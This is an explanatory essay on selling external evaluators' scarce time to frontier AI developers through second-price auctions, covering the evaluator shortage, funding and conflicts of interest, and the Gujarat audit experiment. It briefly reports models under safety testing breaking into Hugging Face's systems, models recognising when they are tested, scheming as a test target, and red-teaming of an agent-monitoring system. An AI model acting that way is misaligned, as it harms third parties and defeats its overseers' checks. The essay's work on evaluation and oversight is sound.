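# Auctioning scarce evaluation slots for frontier AI models: truthful bids and the missing price signal in a second-price auction

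## Who evaluates frontier models, and why their time is scarce

External evaluators are organisations outside AI companies that examine those companies' frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and the safety practices around them. Few organisations can do this work, and at least one of the best-known was already short of staff when leading developers promised in autumn 2026 to use external evaluators much more heavily. For now, developers and evaluators decide whose model gets examined, and when, one contract at a time.

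An auction would be another way to allocate evaluators' scarce time. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each developer would submit one secret bid for a block of an evaluator's time. The highest bidder would win and pay the second-highest bid. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Under certain important conditions, no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the block is worth to it. But developers who are unsure what the block is worth learn nothing from each other before they bid. No evaluator or government is publicly known to assign its time this way, and no proposal to do so appears to have been published.

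### What evaluators do, and who they are

Much of the work is dangerous-capability testing, which measures whether a model can do something harmful. According to OpenAI, outside teams tested its GPT-5 model for working autonomously for long stretches, scheming (covertly working against its developers' intentions) and other deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking.

In red-teaming, by contrast, the evaluator attacks a safeguard to find out whether it holds. According to *Updates* from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, one of its staff members spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the internal system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

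Evaluators also review what companies write about their safety practices. In its published Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the dangers it sees in its models and explains why it thinks they are under control. METR has published outside reviews of several sections of these reports.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the evaluator mentioned most often. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. Apollo Research specialises in scheming. Two governments also run testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named both government bodies as outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Larger commercial firms have also entered the field. Curi reported in *Inside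 the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. She also found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the established safety groups as too close to the top AI companies, so not every evaluator listed here would be acceptable to everyone.

Whether any of this counts as auditing is contested. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest.

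An auctioneer would sell *evaluation slots*, each a fixed block of an external evaluator's staff time, with agreed model access, spent on one developer's model. No standard slot exists today. METR's exercise at Anthropic took one person three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organization's current engagement with OpenAI, which puts a team of six inside the company for four months, or as much as 24 person-months. The second job is up to about 35 times as large as the first, so a bid of $2 million for a slot is meaningless unless everyone knows how much work the slot covers.

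### The shortage in 2026

Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in the summer of 2026, a week after OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they hit the usage cap quickly and can't run large or thorough evaluations before the model ships.

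Costs are rising as well. Harder tests use more computing power, and some require expensive inputs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He said the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices there.

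An auction of evaluators' time would affect only some of these shortages. The developer controls the number of days before release and the usage cap, so an evaluator can't sell either one. Computing power is mostly a matter of money. The evaluator does control the working time of staff who know how to test these models, and the best evidence on how scarce that time is concerns METR.

When Business Insider visited METR's office in July 2026, METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* ("Even $500,000 a year can't attract hires as the AI safety industry faces a talent shortage"; 金融界, 2026) relayed these figures to Chinese readers. Barnes said that METR would ideally grow many times over and could already raise the money it needed, but that a shortage of talent held it back. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many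 questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

The head of an organisation that is hiring has some reason to say this. But METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, a large sum for 35 people, which supports what she said about money. The salary also matches a job advertisement. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists a METR research post at $285,548 to $503,116, posted on 10 March and still up on 12 June. The long posting is weaker evidence of difficulty hiring than it looks, since an employer may leave one advertisement open while it hires several people through it. METR's president, Chris Painter, says it pays salaries close to those of the AI companies but can't offer stock. For staff at a fast-growing AI company, the stock may be worth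 more than the salary.

The workload per model is growing too. UK AISI has argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life: when it passes the previous state of the art, when it gains new tools such as web search, or when other people's research makes new abilities easier to draw out. A developer following this advice would want several slots for each model.

### Pledges and legal duties

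Demand for outside evaluators jumped in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that day that his company would do the same, with "employee level" access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

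According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). METR appears on both companies' lists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the Anthropic team at six people, so about a sixth of METR's summer headcount was working with one developer.

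Legal requirements are weaker than the pledges. In the United States, the federal process was still voluntary in mid-September 2026, and Curi described a general consensus that swift action from Washington was unlikely. Business Insider's summer report mentioned a bill under discussion that would require developers of large models to undergo third-party security audits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model, but does not require them to involve any.

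Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, though providers may do that testing in-house. A voluntary code of practice under the Act commits its signatories to use independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. The code also excuses companies that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

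So most of the demand comes from pledges, which affects what a slot is worth. A developer that legally cannot release a model without an outside evaluation would pay up to what it would lose by not releasing it. A developer that has only made a pledge would pay less, because it can delay the evaluation, narrow its scope or pick a different evaluator, with some damage to its reputation.

### How slots change hands today

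According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public information typically do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Brundage and colleagues call for standardised terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

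Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these contracts in unusual detail. Transluce staff, each approved by OpenAI, will work on site for six weeks from early December 2026, reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

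That last term is common among the nonprofits. METR accepts computing power from frontier AI companies but takes no money from them or their staff. An auction's payment rule would have to work around this. Without a price, who gets evaluated depends on who already knows whom, which evaluator the developer trusts with its secrets, and which project the evaluator's staff find most worthwhile. METR's list of published work gives some idea of the result. From March to early November 2026, it shows eight reviews, tests and red-teaming exercises with a named developer, six with Anthropic and two with OpenAI. That may be a sensible use of METR's time, given how much those two companies were willing to show, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

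Embedded access changes what an evaluation slot involves. Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the embedded evaluators Anthropic envisions would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees.

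Embedded placements are harder to auction than pre-release tests. A pre-release test is a fairly standard job that one competent team could do about as well as another. An embedded placement lasts for months, ties up several people at once, and depends on the developer clearing those particular people. It also exposes them to secrets that would be valuable to rivals, so OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A team that has spent four months inside one company can't move immediately to the next highest bidder. A single slot is still a workable unit for analysis, but as evaluation moves closer to embedding, a slot with METR at OpenAI and a slot with METR at Anthropic increasingly become different goods.

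### Is staff time really the limit?

Auctioning evaluation slots makes sense only if there are fewer slots than developers who want them. In 2024, METR acknowledged that it was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every top developer at short notice. But it considered developers' willingness to share access and information the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that took little of its own labour. If that were still true, an auction would draw few bidders and the price would sit at or near the minimum.

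Since then, at least OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators more access, and the work has come to require far more staff. In 2024 METR cited embedding an employee to observe a company's processes as an example of a less labour-intensive arrangement, but in 2026 the Anthropic placement took six people. Barnes's statement that talent limits METR more than money dates from this later period, although she did not compare talent with access.

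There is a strong argument that access is still the root problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seem "downstream" of the fact that companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. The new placements partly support his view. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms did not meet the September pledge. Even when evaluators have deep access, the public may see little of what they find. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October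 2026* (2026), METR could share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

Experienced staff now seem to be the main limit on embedded work at developers that have agreed to it, while access is probably still the main limit on pre-release testing and on anything a developer would rather not show. The evidence that staff are the main limit on embedded work is decent but indirect, consisting of hiring trouble, a small headcount, and overlapping commitments. A record of developers that asked for an evaluator's time and were turned away would settle the question, but no evaluator has published one.

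The shortage may also ease. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Painter thinks the field could grow very quickly once industry norms or government rules become clear. But new capacity takes time to become useful, and a developer that wants its evaluation to convince sceptics may not see a newly trained team at a consultancy as a close substitute for METR.

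The seller in any auction would therefore have to fix the terms of access before bidding starts. Otherwise a developer could win a slot and then let the evaluators see very little, wasting their scarce time.

### A short auction vocabulary

A developer's *value* for a slot is the most it would pay, given everything it expects to gain and lose from being evaluated. It might gain by catching a fault before release, keeping a public pledge or reassuring customers, and lose through a damaging report or a delayed launch. Its value can therefore be low, or even negative, if it has a great deal to hide. A *truthful bid* is one equal to the bidder's value, whether or not the bidder is honest about its model. A *reserve price* is the lowest price the seller will accept for the slot.

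Three auction formats matter here. They differ in what bidders can see and what the winner pays.

| Format | What bidders see before committing | What the winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Nothing about rivals' bids | Its own bid |
| Sealed second-price (Vickrey) | Nothing about rivals' bids | The second-highest bid |
| Ascending | The current price and, in some versions, who has dropped out | The price at which the last rival drops out |

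In a first-price auction, a bidder that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it bids less and has to guess how much less it can bid and still win. The second-price rule removes that guess, because a bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. In an ascending auction, the familiar kind with a rising price, a bidder only needs to decide at each moment whether to stay in.

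The best auction format depends heavily on what bidders know. With *private values*, each bidder knows its own value and would not change it after learning what its rivals know. A developer that wants a slot only to meet a contractual deadline is close to this case, since it knows what missing the deadline would cost. With *interdependent values*, rivals' information would change a bidder's estimate of its own value. Suppose several developers train their models in similar ways, and one has privately found that the method produces models that hide their mistakes. If the others knew this, they would think their own models more likely to have a fault and would value an evaluation differently.

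*Price discovery* is the way bidding reveals information that helps participants judge what an item is worth. In an ascending auction, bidders get some of this information while they can still act on it. For example, a developer that sees its rivals stay in at 5 million dollars may reconsider its own limit. In a sealed auction, whether first-price or second-price, every bidder must commit before seeing any rival's bid.

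## A second-price auction for one slot: the rule, the proof and the payment

Suppose an evaluator has one slot and four developers want it. In this invented example, developer A would pay up to $9 million, B up to $6 million, C up to $4 million and D up to $1 million. These figures depend partly on how likely each developer thinks an evaluation is to find a serious fault in its model, but the auction works the same way wherever they come from. Assume for now that each developer knows its own figure and keeps it secret.

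### Running the auction

The seller (the evaluator itself, or a body acting for it) starts by describing the lot: the dates, the number of staff, the access the winner must provide, the questions the evaluators will study, and the rules for publishing the findings. Evaluators have already drafted terms that a seller could borrow. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and another without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. Developers may mark confidential business information for redaction from its reports, but may not use redaction to hide bad results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, calls for embedded teams to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

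Fixing the terms before the bidding also makes the bids comparable. If the terms were still negotiable afterwards, A might bid 9 million for a light evaluation while B bid 6 million for a thorough one.

Next the seller decides whom to admit. It checks that each developer can pay and that no connection between developer and evaluator would discredit the evaluation. If a member of the evaluation team holds shares in C, the seller has to replace that person or turn C away before the auction, because afterwards the slot may already belong to C. The seller can also check safety at this stage. SecureBio, for example, reserves the right to decline an evaluation when it sees too little protection against harmful use of its tests.

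Suppose staffing the slot costs 2 million dollars (again an invented figure) and the seller sets that as the reserve price. D can no longer win. The reserve works like an extra bid from the seller. At a reserve of 7 million, A would win and pay 7 million; at 10 million, nobody would get the slot, although A was willing to pay 9 million. The seller can publish the reserve or keep it secret, but must fix it before seeing any bids. Otherwise it could see A's bid of 9 million and set a reserve of 8.9 million. A lone bidder who wins pays the reserve. Goethe designed a sale of this kind in 1797, in which a publisher made an offer for a manuscript against a secret reserve, but according to *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000), his agent failed to carry out the procedure correctly.

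Each developer submits one number by a deadline. This step needs more policing than in a first-price auction, because the winner must rely on someone else's report of the second-highest bid. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, worried that a seller might plant a late fake bid just under the top one. In the example, a fake bid of 8.9 million would cost A an extra 2.9 million. Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids, then hand them to the seller together. The seller would also show the winner the second-highest bid as proof of the price. Vickrey saw that this would not stop every fraud. A and a corrupt selling agent could pay B to keep quiet, and A would then owe only C's 4 million. He thought such corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it.

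The seller then opens the bids. If all four developers have bid their values, the bids are 9, 6, 4 and 1 million dollars. A wins the slot and pays B's bid of 6 million. A is 3 million better off than without the slot, and the other three pay nothing. If two developers tie for the highest bid, the seller draws lots.

### Why no other bid does better

In a second-price auction for a single slot, bidding one's value is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do.

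A values the slot at 9 million and does not know what its rivals will bid. Of the rival bids, only the highest matters to A. This bid is *m*, and the seller's reserve counts as a rival bid. If A bids more than *m*, it wins and pays *m*, for a net gain of 9 − *m*. If A bids less than *m*, it pays nothing and gains nothing. A's bid does not affect *m*, so A does best by winning whenever *m* is below 9 and losing whenever *m* is above 9, which a bid of 9 ensures.

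The table compares a truthful bid with an overbid of $11 million and an underbid of $7 million for different values of *m*. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| A's bid | Highest rival bid (*m*) | Result of that bid | Result of bidding 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | Wins, gains 3 | Wins, gains 3 |
| 11 | 10 | Wins, loses 1 | No slot, 0 |
| 11 | 12 | No slot, 0 | No slot, 0 |
| 7 | 6 | Wins, gains 3 | Wins, gains 3 |
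| 7 | 8 | No slot, 0 | Wins, gains 1 |
| 7 | 10 | No slot, 0 | No slot, 0 |

The overbid changes the result only when *m* falls between 9 and 11, and then A pays more for the slot than it is worth to A. The underbid changes the result only when *m* falls between 7 and 9, and then A misses a slot it could have won at a profit.

The same holds for any value *v* and any other bid *b*. If *b* is above *v*, the result changes only when *m* lies between them, and the bidder then loses *m* − *v*. If *b* is below *v*, the result again changes only when *m* lies between them, and the bidder misses a gain of *v* − *m*. Neither kind of bid does better in a tie. If A bids 11 and ties with a rival, it has an even chance of losing 2 million. If it bids 7 and ties with a rival, it has an even chance of missing a gain of 2 million. This reasoning applies to every bidder, so none can do better than bid its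 true value, whatever the others bid. Economists call such a rule *strategy-proof*.

The proof doesn't require A to know how many rivals it has or what they think the slot is worth, and it holds even if they bid foolishly. A's attitude to risk doesn't matter either. But the proof does assume that values are private, that A cares only about getting the slot and what it pays, that the bidders have no side deals, and that the seller follows the rules. With several slots for sale, the proof can fail for the simplest extensions of the rule.

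Given the actual rival bids, A would have won and paid 6 million with any bid above 6 million. Before A knows those bids, its true value of 9 million is the only bid sure to do at least as well as any other.

### Why the loser's bid sets the price

A bid of 9 million in this auction works like telling an agent to buy the slot at any price up to 9 million. Changing that limit changes the prices at which the agent will buy, but the price itself is set by the highest losing bid. There is also an economic reason to charge that amount. Without A, B would have won the slot, which was worth 6 million to it, so A's payment of 6 million covers the value B loses by being displaced.

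Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid and concluded that this would not be better. Under a third-price rule and truthful bids, A would pay C's 4 million. But B, which values the slot at 6 million, could have bid 10 million, beaten A, paid 4 million and gained 2 million. Bidders would therefore bid above their values, and they would again have to guess what their rivals would do to decide how far above.

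In a first-price auction, a bidder has to guess how far below its value to bid, because a lower bid raises its profit if it wins but reduces its chance of winning.

Vickrey solved a simple version of this problem. Each of *N* bidders draws its value at random from the same range, with every value equally likely, and all the bidders know this. They care only about their average gain. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its method while the others keep theirs, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, or three-quarters if there are four bidders.

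To apply this to the example, suppose each developer believes that its rivals' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 million dollars. A then bids 6.75 million, B 4.5 million, C 3 million and D 0.75 million. It is easy to check that A has no better bid. If A bids *x* million, it beats a given rival when three-quarters of that rival's value is less than *x*, which has probability 2*x*/15 as long as *x* is no more than 7.5. It beats all three with the cube of that probability. A's average gain is therefore (9 − *x*) × (2*x*/15)³, which is largest at *x* = 6.75:

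- At a bid of 6 million, A wins 51% of the time and gains 1.54 million on average.
- At 6.75 million, A wins 73% of the time and gains 1.64 million on average.
- At 7.5 million, A is certain to win and gains 1.5 million.

In this symmetrical case, Vickrey found that first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same amount on average, because bidders in a first-price auction bid below their values by just enough to offset the winner paying less than its bid in a second-price auction. Second-price income varies more, though. With four bidders, its variance is 8/3 times that of first-price income, which would matter to an evaluator that relied on it to pay staff.

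The first-price calculation depends on shared and accurate beliefs, and it is hard to see where AI developers would get them. If A expected weak competition and bid only 4.2 million, B would win with 4.5 million, and the slot would go to a developer that values it less. Vickrey thought first-price bidding was likely to misallocate items this way when bidders differ a lot in their information or in how badly others expect them to want the item. First-price bidding also takes more research, because to bid well A would have to find out about its rivals' release dates, public pledges and internal safety worries. Under the second-price rule, A can ignore all this and study only what the slot is worth to itself, which Vickrey counted among the rule's main advantages.

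Vickrey started from a proposal by the economist Abba Lerner that a state agency could correct imperfectly competitive markets through what Lerner called counterspeculation. Vickrey asked how the agency would learn the right prices, since buyers and sellers would have reason to misreport their demand and supply. He found payment rules that would make honest reports the best policy, but he doubted that their cost to the state could ever be justified for finely divisible goods. A single indivisible item was much easier, because an ordinary ascending auction already gives it to whoever values it most. He looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would do the same for construction contracts, property sales and the like. Stamp dealers were already using a similar rule. Lucking-Reiley traced mail sales that charged one small increment above the second-highest bid back to 1893. Vickrey wanted items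 to go to the people who valued them most, and did not design the rule to reveal anything else about the bidders.

### Who should receive the money

A now owes 6 million dollars. The proof depends on what bidders pay but not on who receives the money, which is useful for evaluators.

The obvious recipient of the payment is the evaluator that does the work, but METR would presumably refuse, since it takes no money from AI companies. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and discloses in its public reports which firms paid. But an auction price could be well above cost. If an assessment cost 2 million dollars and the price was 6 million, the evaluator would make a profit of 4 million dollars from the company it was about to examine.

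The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's letter would not necessarily object to such a payment. They ask that evaluators accept no payment or reward contingent on their findings, and A owes its 6 million whatever the evaluators find. But they also ask for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report, which is much harder for an auction to provide. If the report on A is harsh, A and its rivals may find a slot with the same evaluator less attractive, and the next one may sell for 3 million instead of 6. The evaluator's staff would know that its income depended on its findings, even though no contract linked the two.

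A version of this problem exists wherever a company hires its own auditor. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

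### Separating the price from the evaluator's income

One solution is to put a fund between the developer and the evaluator. A pays its 6 million dollars into the fund, and the fund pays the evaluator a flat fee set before the auction, say 2.5 million. The evaluator earns the same fee whichever developer wins, whatever the price, and whatever faults it finds. The fund keeps the other 3.5 million and can use it to train new evaluators, or to top up the fee when a slot sells for less than 2.5 million. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate design problems, and an auction with a fund should do the same. The auction determines which developer gets the slot and how much it pays, and the evaluator's fee can be set separately.

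The fund must not return the surplus to the bidders in proportion to the price, because truthful bidding would then no longer be a dominant strategy. Suppose it returned a tenth of the price to each of the four developers. B would receive 0.6 million when A paid 6 million, and 0.8 million when A paid 8 million. If B were confident that A would outbid it, B would gain by bidding 8 million instead of its true value of 6 million.

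Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a fund of this kind, though without an auction. Leading AI companies would each contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A share of 0.05% would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Their formula has a clear advantage over auction revenue, since a company that disliked last year's report would still contribute the same share. The two could also be combined, with contributions paying the evaluators and an auction deciding only who gets the slots.

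It is unclear whether METR would accept a fee from a fund like this. METR already receives grants from pooled funds and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But most of the money in an evaluation fund would come from AI companies, even if it passed through intermediaries. METR could also do the work without a fee and let the fund spend the whole price on something else.

A fund would leave several conflicts in place. Developers would still supply its income, and if they bought slots voluntarily they could stop. Managers who expected to lose bidders after a harsh report would have a reason to favour lenient evaluators, much as evaluators paid directly by developers would have a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie list personal conflicts that flat fees don't remove, since evaluators may own shares in a former employer or hope for a job at the company they are examining. They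 propose rotating assessors after a set period with one company. METR also relies on free computing power for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and a company that took offence could withdraw it without affecting the fund.

The conflict of interest that an auction preserves most comes from the developer's choice of evaluator. If the fund sells slots with several evaluators in separate auctions, a developer can bid for the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Paying evaluators a flat fee removes their immediate reward for attracting such bids, but the reward would return if the fund later gave more slots to evaluators whose slots sold well.

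### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors get their work and their pay comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. People in the business told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about 200 to 300 US dollars. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements.

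Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. They kept 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
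- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They typically came about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned more. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

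Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Under the new system, these false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

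The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This result is less solid than the one on reporting. It partly reflects extreme readings at a few control plants, and the estimate shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the regulator's leaders approved random allocation, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015.

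For evaluation slots, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that evaluators report differently when the company they examine neither picks nor pays them. It supports a flat fee from a central fund as one part of such a system, but gives much less support to a flat fee alone. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects experimentally, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered. They expected central payment without random assignment to be ineffective, because plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Developers could likewise shop for a lenient evaluator if a fund ran separate auctions for different evaluators.

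A closer copy of the Gujarat system would auction an evaluation without naming the evaluator, then draw one at random from a list of qualified evaluators. This would make it much harder for developers to shop for an evaluator. It would also lower some bids, since a developer that wants METR's name on the report would pay less for a chance of getting it. The draw would work best for standard pre-release tests, because embedded teams need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in getting to know the client.

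Back-checks would be harder to copy. A second team can sample the same chimney with the same instruments a week or two later, but whether a model is hiding its intentions is partly a matter of judgement, and two competent teams might honestly disagree. Every recheck would also use up the staff time that the auction is meant to ration. Gujarat had no such shortage, since more auditors wanted to join the new system than it had plants for. The law there also required the audits, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a developer under a voluntary pledge can decline to bid.

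The experiment provides no evidence about auctions, because the plants did not bid and the fee was based on an estimate of what an honest audit would cost. It provides only a little evidence on whether a market would reward strict evaluators. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. If developers valued a strict evaluator's approval in the same way, a harsh report might raise the price of the next slot instead of lowering it. But the prospect of higher fees had not been enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

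## Selling several slots at once

An evaluator that can staff two engagements at once, as METR apparently could in autumn 2026, has two slots to sell. In this example, the seller offers two identical slots, with no reserve price and a limit of one per developer, to the same four invented developers, who value one slot at 9, 6, 4 and 1 million dollars.

The two highest bidders, A and B, win, and each pays the highest losing bid, which is C's 4 million dollars. The earlier proof still works, because a winner's own bid never sets the price. If each winner instead paid the next bid down, A would pay B's 6 million and B would pay C's 4 million. A could then do better by bidding 5 million, which is less than B's bid, and getting an identical slot for 4 million.

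### When a developer wants more than one slot

Developers may well want several slots, for instance to test a model at several points in its life. Suppose the seller drops the limit of one slot per developer. A would pay 9 million dollars for its first slot and 5 million for a second, while B would pay 6 million and 2 million. C and D still want only one slot each, and bid 4 million and 1 million. The two highest of these six bids are A's 9 million and B's 6 million, so A and B again get one slot each.

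Under the Vickrey rule, each winner pays the value the other developers lose because it takes part. To find developer A's payment, the seller calculates the total value the others would get from the slots if A did not bid, then subtracts the total they get when A bids. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Winner | Value to the others without it | Value to the others with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
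| A | 10 (B's 6 and C's 4) | 6 (B's slot) | 4 |
| B | 14 (A's 9 and 5) | 9 (A's slot) | 5 |

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a shortcut in which a bidder that wins *K* units pays the sum of the *K* highest losing bids made by others. A's losing bid of 5 million counts toward B's payment but not A's. Since no developer's bids affect its own payments, truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy. The shortcut requires that no developer values an extra slot more than the one before it.

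So B pays a million dollars more than A for the same thing, although B values it less. That is hard to explain to B's board, and similar gaps have appeared in real auctions. In 2012 Switzerland auctioned its mobile frequencies in packages, charging each winner roughly the lowest bid that would still have won it the same frequencies. According to ComCom and OFCOM's *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012), Sunrise paid 482 million Swiss francs for 160 megahertz, Swisscom paid 360 million for 255 megahertz, and Orange paid 155 million for 160 megahertz. The comparison is rough because the three mixes of frequencies weren't equally valuable, but Swisscom got at least as much as Sunrise in every band except one. A bidder with large demand can raise its rivals' prices without raising its own, as A does to B. It's also harder for outsiders to learn anything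 from slot prices when identical slots sell for different amounts.

### Charging everyone the same price

The obvious fix is a uniform price, where both winners pay the highest losing bid, but this gives A a reason not to bid for a second slot. The highest losing bid is now A's own 5 million for that slot, so A pays 5 million for the slot it wins and gains 4 million. If A had bid for only one slot, the highest losing bid would have been C's 4 million, and A would have gained 5 million. Economists call it *demand reduction* when a bidder asks for fewer units than it wants in order to pay less for those it wins.

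Here the same developers win either way and only the seller loses, as its income drops from 10 million to 8 million. But suppose A valued its second slot at 7 million. A should then get both slots, since B values one at only 6 million:

- If A bids truthfully under the uniform price, it wins both slots at 6 million each and gains 4 million.
- If A bids for only one slot, it pays 4 million and gains 5 million. The other slot goes to B, which values it less than A does.
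- Under the Vickrey rule, A would pay 6 + 4 = 10 million for both slots and gain 6 million, so it would have no reason to hold back.

Vickrey explicitly recommended the uniform price only for bidders who want one unit each, but many economists missed this caveat. According to *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014), a mistaken extension of single-item results was apparently one reason the US Treasury switched to uniform pricing in 1998.

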